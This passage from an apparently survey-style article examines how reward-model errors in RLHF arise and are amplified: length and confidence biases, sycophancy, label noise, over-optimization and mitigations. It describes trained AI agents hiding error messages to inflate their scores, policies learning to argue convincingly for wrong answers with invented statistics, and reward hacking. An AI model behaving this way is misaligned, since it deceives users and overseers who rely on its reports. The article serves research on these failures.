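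Reducing the effect of length on the score can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two attempts, one that balanced lengths in the training data and one that gave the model a separate output for length. Both weakened the correlation between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labelers favored the longer response. The paper argues that reward models rely on several correlated shortcuts, so a policy that can no longer raise its score through length will exploit another shortcut.

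### Confidence and agreement with the user

A confident tone is harder to measure than length, and the evidence that labelers favor it is less direct. Anthropic's reward model made three errors consistent with this preference, ranking sophisticated but misleading answers above honest admissions of ignorance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) questioned whether a single preference score captures the errors that matter. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite that work as evidence that people approve flawed answers when they sound assertive.

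Researchers have studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, more thoroughly. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they also found that labelers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The same paper notes that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

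Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this preference enters the reward. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Only comparisons between a response that endorses the belief and one that corrects it can raise the score of endorsing relative to correcting. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, endorsing gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it over a correction are positive:

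$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{endorsing response wins})}{P(\text{correcting response wins})}\right]>0$$

An endorsing response can win most comparisons and still score lower than the corrections do on average. Suppose it beats each of nine vague corrections 60% of the time, but a tenth correction is so clear that it beats that one only 1% of the time. The endorsing response wins 54% of the labels overall, but $B$ is about $-0.09$, so the corrections have a slightly higher average score. A few very clear corrections in the data could therefore help a lot.

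The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions. They added a wrong belief to each question, for example by having the user suggest an incorrect answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled many responses to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

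These figures don't isolate the influence of labelers. A reward model may favor a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ability to recognize accurate corrections affects the result. The model may also have learned to favor agreeable answers before it was trained on any preference labels.

Labelers might favor responses that agree with a user's false belief because agreeing seems kinder or because they hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the second cause makes sycophancy worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. If they are right, having someone else judge the responses would help, except with misconceptions that most people hold.

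### Labelers who see only part of the work

Careful labelers can also share an error because they all lack the same information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who judges an AI agent from a log that omits some of what happened. The person forms a belief about the events behind the log and prefers the log that suggests the better outcome. A reward model fitted to these choices learns

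$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Here $s$ is what the agent did, $o(s)$ is the resulting log, $B$ is the person's belief about what could have produced the log, and $G$ is the true value. Training then favors work that looks good to this person.

The researchers define two kinds of bad behavior that can result. In deceptive inflation, the policy earns a higher learned score than the best policy and makes people overestimate its work more. In overjustification, the policy makes people underestimate its work less than the best policy's, but it performs worse. The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Under that assumption, a policy that is optimal for the learned score but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that is not optimal for the learned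 score. The argument extends to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 points if the user sees the error and −8 if the agent hides it, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A labeler who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the step, so the empty log scores $0.1\times(-8)=-0.8$. Hiding the error therefore raises the learned score from −5 to −0.8 but lowers the true value from −5 to −8. It would still raise the learned score unless the labeler put the chance of a hidden failure at 62.5% or higher.

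Suspicion doesn't always help. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the user dislikes. Suppose success is worth 10 points, failure is worth −5, detailed logging subtracts 2, and installation succeeds 90% of the time. The best policy installs quietly and averages 8.5 points. A labeler who thinks an empty log has only a 30% chance of meaning success gives that log 3 points, so under this labeler's scoring, quiet installation averages 2.2 and detailed logging averages 6.5. The agent therefore learns to turn on detailed logging, a behavior called overjustification.

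If a more trusting labeler gives success a 70% chance, an empty log scores 7, and the agent can get that score by skipping the installation. No level of trust leads to quiet installation in this example, because skipping always leaves an empty log and never produces an error.

Letting labelers see everything would solve the problem in this model, since unlimited comparisons would then determine $G$ up to a constant. When that isn't possible, a developer who knows what labelers believe can build those beliefs into the reward model. This works only if no two different value functions would produce the same choices, which is true in the second example but not the first. In the first, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the labels determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward model could assign an absurdly high value to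 successful installations with suppressed errors and still fit every label.

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with modeling the labeler's beliefs on four simulated versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and modeling beliefs led to the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels still left the values ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors. In practice, developers don't know what each labeler believes about a long log, and labelers may not form detailed beliefs about it.

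### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

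For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but it raised human approval.

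| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluation errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

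The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Guessing would produce errors half the time, so the reading evaluators weren't much better than chance to begin with, and in one case they ended up worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs.

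After RLHF, the reading model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. During RLHF, the policy for the reading task received only a short piece of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of these pieces didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to check its answers. In the replication, a trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

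They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer base model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. They then ran the new setup with text missing from the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the learned score rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, although it clearly prevented the model from learning the task.

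According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. But the evaluators in the experiment had the passage, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to give the reward model the relevant text. The critics didn't repeat the human study, rerun the other reading setup or retrain the programming model. They found a smaller problem in the programming task, where roughly a third of prompts were cut short.

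The original experiment is good evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more persuasive when the reward can't track correctness, though it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### AI judges as labelers

Replacing labelers with an AI judge makes labels cheaper and can reduce careless mistakes. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid about \$600 for roughly 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5, or 1.3 cents each. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. This removes the effect of order, but it doesn't remove a preference for longer or more confident responses, because that preference favors the same response in both orders.

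Asking the same judge again adds little information. If the errors in $n$ labels have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. With a correlation of 0.8, 101 labels from one judge are worth only 1.25 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, which might be more typical of separate people on an ordinary question, they are worth about 17. Using several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on similar data may make similar errors.

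Measured agreement between AI judges and people varies a lot with the task. GPT-3.5 matched the majority of three people on 60.5% of Bansal's comparisons, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. A fourth person matched that majority on 62.7%. Ali and colleagues found 85% agreement for GPT-4o-mini, but on a different kind of judgment, so the gap between the two models' figures doesn't measure how much AI judges have improved.

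Since shared errors raise agreement, a developer who picks the judge that agrees most with labelers may be selecting for the labelers' biases.

AI judges share some of human labelers' biases. JudgeBiasBench, one of the benchmarks used to evaluate *BiasReducer*, includes tests for preferences based on length, assertiveness and sycophancy, which researchers have also found in people. But *Reward Bias Substitution* cites findings that AI judges favor verbose answers in a different way from human labelers. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges' evaluations depend heavily on features that people disagree about, such as response style. Switching from human labelers to an AI judge may therefore replace one bias with another.

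Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by models, neither of which has to copy labelers' preference for agreement. Their argument is most convincing where a program can check the answer, but the check still has to be thorough. In Wen's experiment, the programming reward came from automatic tests, and the policy still learned to write wrong programs that passed the simple tests.

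### Helping labelers and modeling their mistakes

A developer could instead give labelers an AI assistant. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) reported that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant answered difficult questions better than either the assistant or unaided people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to be right. The improvement may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest.

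That strategy can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, even if nobody catches a mistake. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the assistant is right 70% of the time, the pair scores $0.3+0.7\times0.7=79\%$. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 96.5%, so the advantage over the assistant alone shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1.5.

Recchia and colleagues then recruited 192 people for questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. For example, a three-point drop in accuracy on the questions the model got right would cancel a nine-point gain on those it got wrong, so a developer has to decide which errors matter more. In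 a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, some with a research guide written by GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Automatic detection can't yet replace better human judgment. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that detected deliberately planted code flaws with an AUROC of 99.3%, but it did little better than guessing on the misleading programs that RLHF had produced.

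*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes keeping the labels and changing the Bradley-Terry model to reflect how closely a labeler's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a test where labelers were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models assigned more value to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

If such a model only reduces the weight of unreliable labels, the confident wrong answer from the opening example still wins, by a smaller margin. To reverse the ranking, the model has to account for the direction of the error. If a confident tone adds 1.5 points to a response's apparent score, subtracting those points turns the wrong answer's lead of 0.41 into a deficit of 1.09, and the right answer would win three times out of four.

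The developer still needs to estimate the 1.5, and one way is to compare a confident and a hedged version of the same correct answer. If the confident version wins 82% of the time, the gap is about 1.5. But people may reasonably prefer a correct answer without unnecessary hedging, and subtracting the full 1.5 would then penalize justified confidence.

Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a user's false belief. They choose the smallest penalty that prevents training from making the policy more sycophantic, and prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible. They haven't tested it, although they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. The method requires knowing which beliefs are false and reliably detecting agreement. A response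 can endorse a claim through what it includes or leaves out, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

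## How training a policy magnifies errors in the reward model

Most of the reward models that Shen and colleagues tested kept at least 88% of their peak accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped. But policies trained on such reward models can be much worse than one would expect from that figure.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, report both halves of this puzzle. They fitted reward models with 3 billion parameters to HH-RLHF and tested them on RewardBench. Accuracy was 66.5% with the original labels, 65.8% with 20% of them flipped and 64.4% with 40% flipped. In a separate experiment they used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one policy on a clean reward model and another on a reward model fitted to 30% flipped labels. The clean policy had a win rate of 74.3% and the noisy one 48.7%. (The figures add up to more than 100%, so the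 two policies weren't competing with each other. The opponent was probably a set of reference responses, as elsewhere in the paper.)

The researchers also tracked quality during training with a gold reward model, which stands in for true human preference. The clean policy's gold score kept improving, while the noisy policy's fell late in training. The noisy policy also moved further from its starting point.

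Part of the puzzle arises because a reward model with 66.5% accuracy is only 16.5 points better than guessing. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs fell from 68.1% to 60.0%, which is almost half of the advantage over guessing. With Skywork-Reward, a more carefully curated dataset, RewardBench accuracy fell from 83.9% to 60.6%. But lower accuracy alone doesn't explain why a policy would improve for a while and then get worse.

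### Choosing the best-scored response

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without errors, the top-scoring of 16 responses would on average be 1.77 standard deviations above average in quality. With them, it is only 1.25 above, because its score usually includes a positive error.

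Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and average zero, a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,s$$

In the example, the top score averages 2.50, but the quality of the response that earns it averages half that, 1.25. Choosing by score still improves quality, and choosing from more responses improves it further. The best-scored of 1,000 responses has an average quality of 2.29. Larger errors shrink the improvement but never reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore conclude that when training makes responses worse, the cause must be something other than independent normal error.

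### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose the scores are perfect except for one response in 1,000, which has some oddity that adds a huge bonus to its score, unrelated to its quality. The bonuses vary so much that whenever the sample contains any of these responses, the one with the largest bonus is chosen. The table gives the true quality of the chosen response, in standard deviations above average. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the starting policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

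| Responses sampled | KL divergence | Perfect scores | Ordinary error on every response | Huge error on one response in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The scores with ordinary errors rank random pairs of responses correctly 75% of the time, and the scores with rare errors do so 99.9% of the time. The less accurate scores are still the better guide when the developer chooses from 1,000 responses. A test on random pairs rarely includes the unusual responses that determine which one is chosen.

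Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies get an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the starting model. For example, suppose a response has a starting probability of one in a billion and an erroneous score of 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises its average score by 100 points, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. When errors are light-tailed, however, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach ever higher true quality.

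Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error. For current reward models, a more likely problem is that errors are larger for some kinds of response than for others.

### Poor coverage

Coverage is how well the responses people judged resemble those the trained policy will produce. Randomly flipped labels do the most damage where coverage is poor. Suppose people prefer an ordinary response to an odd kind of response 80% of the time. If the dataset has 500 comparisons between the two, flipping 30% of the labels will almost never make the odd kind win a majority. If it has only five, the odd kind wins a majority 6% of the time without flips and 28% with them.

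If the training data had five comparisons for each of 100 unusual kinds of response, flipped labels would raise the number of kinds that look better than ordinary responses from about 6 to about 28. Test accuracy would barely change, because few test pairs include these unusual responses. But policy training raises the probability of whatever scores highest, so it would shift the policy toward those 28 kinds.

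The KL penalty may be too weak to stop this. Suppose one of the odd kinds makes up one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses. Its true quality is 1 point lower than the rest, but the reward model scores it 2 points higher. The reward model's average error is then only 0.003 points. A policy that produced only this kind would have a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, about 6.9, from the starting policy. At the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.35, far less than the 2 points gained. The optimal policy therefore produces the odd kind almost every time, and true quality falls by a point.

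Fluri and colleagues proved the general result that low error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related finding by Zhu and colleagues (2023). A policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on deliberately pessimistic scores succeeds, provided the data meet a coverage condition. In the example, pessimism would mean lowering the score of any kind of response that has only five comparisons.

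### The rise and fall of true quality

Over-optimization can occur even without wrong labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as their gold reward model and had it label 100,000 pairs, always in favor of the response it scored higher, so every label was correct by the gold standard. When they optimized against smaller reward models fitted to these labels, the gold score first rose and then fell.

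They found formulas that describe the curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score is approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setup, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Because KL divergence is $d^2$, the gain reaches zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding multiple is $e^2$, about 7.4. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

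Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimize faster. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization. Held-out results may therefore be a useful guide to how well reward models hold up when they learn from the same kind of clean data.

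Aouad and colleagues worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, it grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons thus raises the limit set by the data by only 12%. A developer should also let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, because a larger budget adds risk but no achievable gain.

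In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It also held when labelers' choices followed the Bradley-Terry model instead of always favoring the better response, though noisier choices can lower the gain the theory guarantees. However, the theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so it leaves out misleading patterns that a reward model learns from some responses and applies to others, such as a preference for longer responses.

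### Policies trained on noisy labels

The 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler from the first section used copies of T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, as the policies and an 11-billion-parameter model from the same family as the gold reward model. The starting policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. They corrupted the gold labels in one of three ways and trained the policy with DPO. Random noise flipped each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise made mistakes more likely when the two gold scores were close. For Gaussian noise, the researchers added a random error to each gold score before comparing the two.

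At the same noise rate, the three types of noise did similar harm on both tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy fell gradually as the noise rate rose to 30%, and steeply above 40%. The trained policy still won more than half the time when 45% of labels were wrong, but not when the labels were completely random.

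The information lost to label noise probably explains much of this shape. A dataset with flip rate $\varepsilon$ holds about as much information as a clean dataset $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times its size (see the section on random errors). That is 64% of its size at a flip rate of 10%, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. A large dataset can lose most of its information and still have enough to rank common kinds of response, until very little is left.

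These policies coped with 30% noise much better than the PPO policy that Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained. One likely reason is that DPO learned from a fixed set of responses, all written by the starting policy, so coverage was good. PPO keeps generating new responses and reinforces those that score well, including any that the reward model overrates. Consistent with this, Zhang, Jing and colleagues found that flipping 20% of labels lowered a DPO policy's win rate on helpfulness only from 86.0% to 83.5%, counting ties as half a win. But the noise rates and models differ too much to prove that the algorithm was the cause. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which DPO policies improved and then got worse.

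*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) explains mathematically why ranking accuracy can stay high despite so much noise. It analyzes DPO and related methods when training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. The theory assumes that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters with opposite preferences. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until the flip rate, $\varepsilon$, comes close to 50%. The gap between 50% and the highest flip rate at which this holds shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data roughly halves the gap. If the clusters overlap, the data needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

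Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. Researchers flipped up to half of the labels while training the model to recognize statements that express particular traits. The model stayed accurate with more flipped labels when the trait was a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between parties who can't communicate) than when it was a desire to remove safety precautions. The distance between the clusters was 18.3 for acausal trades and 5.1 for removing safety precautions. Two traits are too few to show that safety-related preferences are generally harder to learn from noisy labels.

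The theory covers new examples of the same kind as the training data, so it helps explain why accuracy holds up despite flipped labels, but it doesn't predict what happens when a policy produces unfamiliar responses. Im and Li leave reinforcement learning with new feedback as an open question.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers can limit over-optimization by strengthening the KL penalty or stopping training early. In the coverage example, raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 would cut the odd kind's share of responses from nearly all to about 5%. But it would equally reduce the share of a rare kind of response that deserved its 2-point advantage, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a score is right.

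Experiments are consistent with this limitation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger KL term in DPO generally failed to offset noisy labels and sometimes made the policy worse. To know when to stop training, a developer needs evidence from outside the reward model, such as human comparisons between the starting policy's responses and those from several later points in training.

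Removing close pairs worked better in the same study. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the gold reward model was at least 80% confident. This consistently improved policies trained with stochastic or Gaussian noise, although it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. In practice, a developer has no gold reward model and would have to estimate confidence with a model trained on the noisy labels, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

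### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models fitted separately to the same comparisons. Their scores tend to be similar for familiar responses and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so a developer can apply pessimism by lowering the score wherever they differ, for example by using the lowest score in the set. If three reward models each independently overrated one response in 1,000, all three would overrate the same response only once in a billion.

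*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of small reward models (44 million parameters each) on noisy labels. The ensembles improved results and reduced over-optimization when 35% of labels were wrong. When 25% were wrong, the policy's quality stayed near its best through 10,000 steps of PPO with a small KL penalty. The paper concludes that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

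This conclusion is too strong for reward models in general. Members of an ensemble learn from the same labels, so if an unusual kind of response has only five labels and three are wrong, every member may overrate it. Errors that most labelers share would also mislead every member. A later paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

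Zhang, Jing and colleagues propose training two reward models together, with each learning only from the pairs in each batch that the other scores as most plausible. With 40% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.4% to 74.4%. With the original labels, the two models averaged 77.0%, compared with 68.8% for an ensemble of two models trained separately. The researchers discarded 30% of pairs at the highest noise rate and 20% otherwise, so they relied partly on knowing how much noise they had added.

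A Bayesian reward model represents its uncertainty with probability distributions, which avoids training several models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents one that scores each response by adding up non-negative factors, using learned weights. Training pushes most factors and weights toward zero, so that the model relies on fewer superficial features. On a test in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model.

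With 40% label noise, the Bayesian reward model's accuracy was up to 16.7% higher than an ordinary reward model's. As best-of-$n$ sampling chose from more responses, using the ordinary model led to over-optimization, while the Bayesian model's scores continued to track the gold reward. However, with one base model and 400,000 training examples, the Bayesian model scored 79.5% on RewardBench, behind 80.7% for InfoRM, an earlier method.

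The paper's evidence on trained policies is weaker than it looks. It reports that PPO with the Bayesian reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 62.8% to 75.0%. But the starting model's eight listed scores average 67.5%, so the gain is 7.5 points, and about two thirds of it comes from a single trivia test. For a second model, the paper reports a gain of 6.6 points, but the gain calculated from the listed scores is only 0.2. Four of the five other reward models gave slightly better results with that second model.

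Human judgments were more encouraging, as two experts who compared 50 pairs of responses preferred the trained Llama policy in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%. This shows that training helped, but not that an ordinary reward model would have helped less.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

A developer can address poor coverage by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Once the policy from the coverage example produces the odd kind of response most of the time, a few hundred new comparisons are enough to show that people dislike it, even with 30% of labels flipped. Some of these must pair an odd response with an ordinary one, because comparing two odd responses gives no evidence about how that kind compares with the rest. Training against the refitted reward model may shift the policy toward another overrated kind, so this usually takes several rounds.

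None of the noise experiments described above collected new labels during training, so they don't show how well doing so works with noisy feedback. New labels may also be noisier than the original ones, since Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed less often on summaries written after reinforcement learning. If all the disagreement came from independent random errors, the share of wrong labels rose from about 18% to 27%, and it took twice as many comparisons to get as much information as one clean label provides. New labels also don't correct errors that most labelers share.

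### Tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the policy's answer with a stored correct one. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It avoids many errors of human judgment, but the stored answers can be wrong.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly incorrect answers that Shao and colleagues had used to train a model on mathematics problems, and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program had sometimes failed to recognize the same answer in another format. The earlier experiment had suggested that training on only wrong answers did surprisingly little harm, because the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test was within 5% of that of a model trained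 on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and repeated the training. Accuracy on MATH-500 was then 9.0% lower than with clean data, and accuracy on harder competition problems was 8.5% to 10.0% lower. The policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. The average loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. They found no safe level of noise, but "destructive" is a strong word for a 1.5% loss.

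Independent mistakes in human preference labels tend to cancel, but a wrong stored answer applies to every attempt at that problem, so more attempts don't cancel the error. Lv and colleagues flipped up to 40% of rewards at random and still found large improvements. Zhu and Kang raise a similar objection to that study, that a program that checks answers by fixed rules doesn't make random mistakes.

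The source of the wrong answers matters too. Most of these came from the same base model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so training reinforced mistakes the model was already inclined to make, and the policy earned rewards 149% higher than on clean data. Training on arbitrary wrong numbers did even more harm, leaving the policy less accurate than before training.

Five modified training algorithms also failed to solve the problem. With half of the stored answers wrong, all five ended 3.1% to 7.3% below the standard algorithm trained on clean data. One corrects for a known noise rate, and it failed even though the researchers supplied the true rate. That correction assumes errors are independent and equally likely, much like the corrected loss for flipped preferences.

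Real mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them by hand. They trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy on a separately corrected test set was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original data. Using the noise-correcting algorithm on the original data gave no consistent improvement.

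## Evidence on the safety of trained and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far measured general quality, such as accuracy on held-out labels or how often a trained policy beats the model it started from. Few tested whether distorted feedback makes a system deceive people, encourage dangerous behavior or help with harmful requests. There is less evidence on those questions for systems closer to real products. Researchers have tested reward models on safety questions and trained a few policies, and one developer has publicly explained a failure in a product.

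### Reward-model accuracy on safety questions

The most reassuring result comes from reward models trained on graded preferences. In HelpSteer2, preference labels run from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for about equal. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model that also learns cut-offs that divide the gap between the two responses' scores into seven bands, one for each label. Suppose the band for +2 runs from 1.5 to 3. A pair with a score gap of 2 gets the label +2 with probability $\sigma(3-2)-\sigma(1.5-2)$, about 35%, and every other label is less likely.

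The researchers corrupted the training labels in two ways. Shift noise moved a label one level up or down with equal probability. Random noise replaced it with any of the seven labels, each equally likely. They then tested the models on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench. In the table, the share of reversed preferences follows from how the noise was defined, while the researchers measured the accuracies.

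| Corrupted training labels | Clear preferences reversed | Safety, RewardBench | Safety, RM-Bench | Harder chat questions, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.7% | 87.3% | 72.8% |
| All shifted | 0% | 85.3% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| 25% random | 11% | 88.5% | 83.9% | 67.8% |
| 50% random | 21% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| 75% random | 32% | 74.3% | 81.5% | 54.8% |
| All random | 43% | 48.0% | 39.8% | 44.1% |

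Safety accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 74% and 90% except when the labels were fully random. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal, which survives label corruption.

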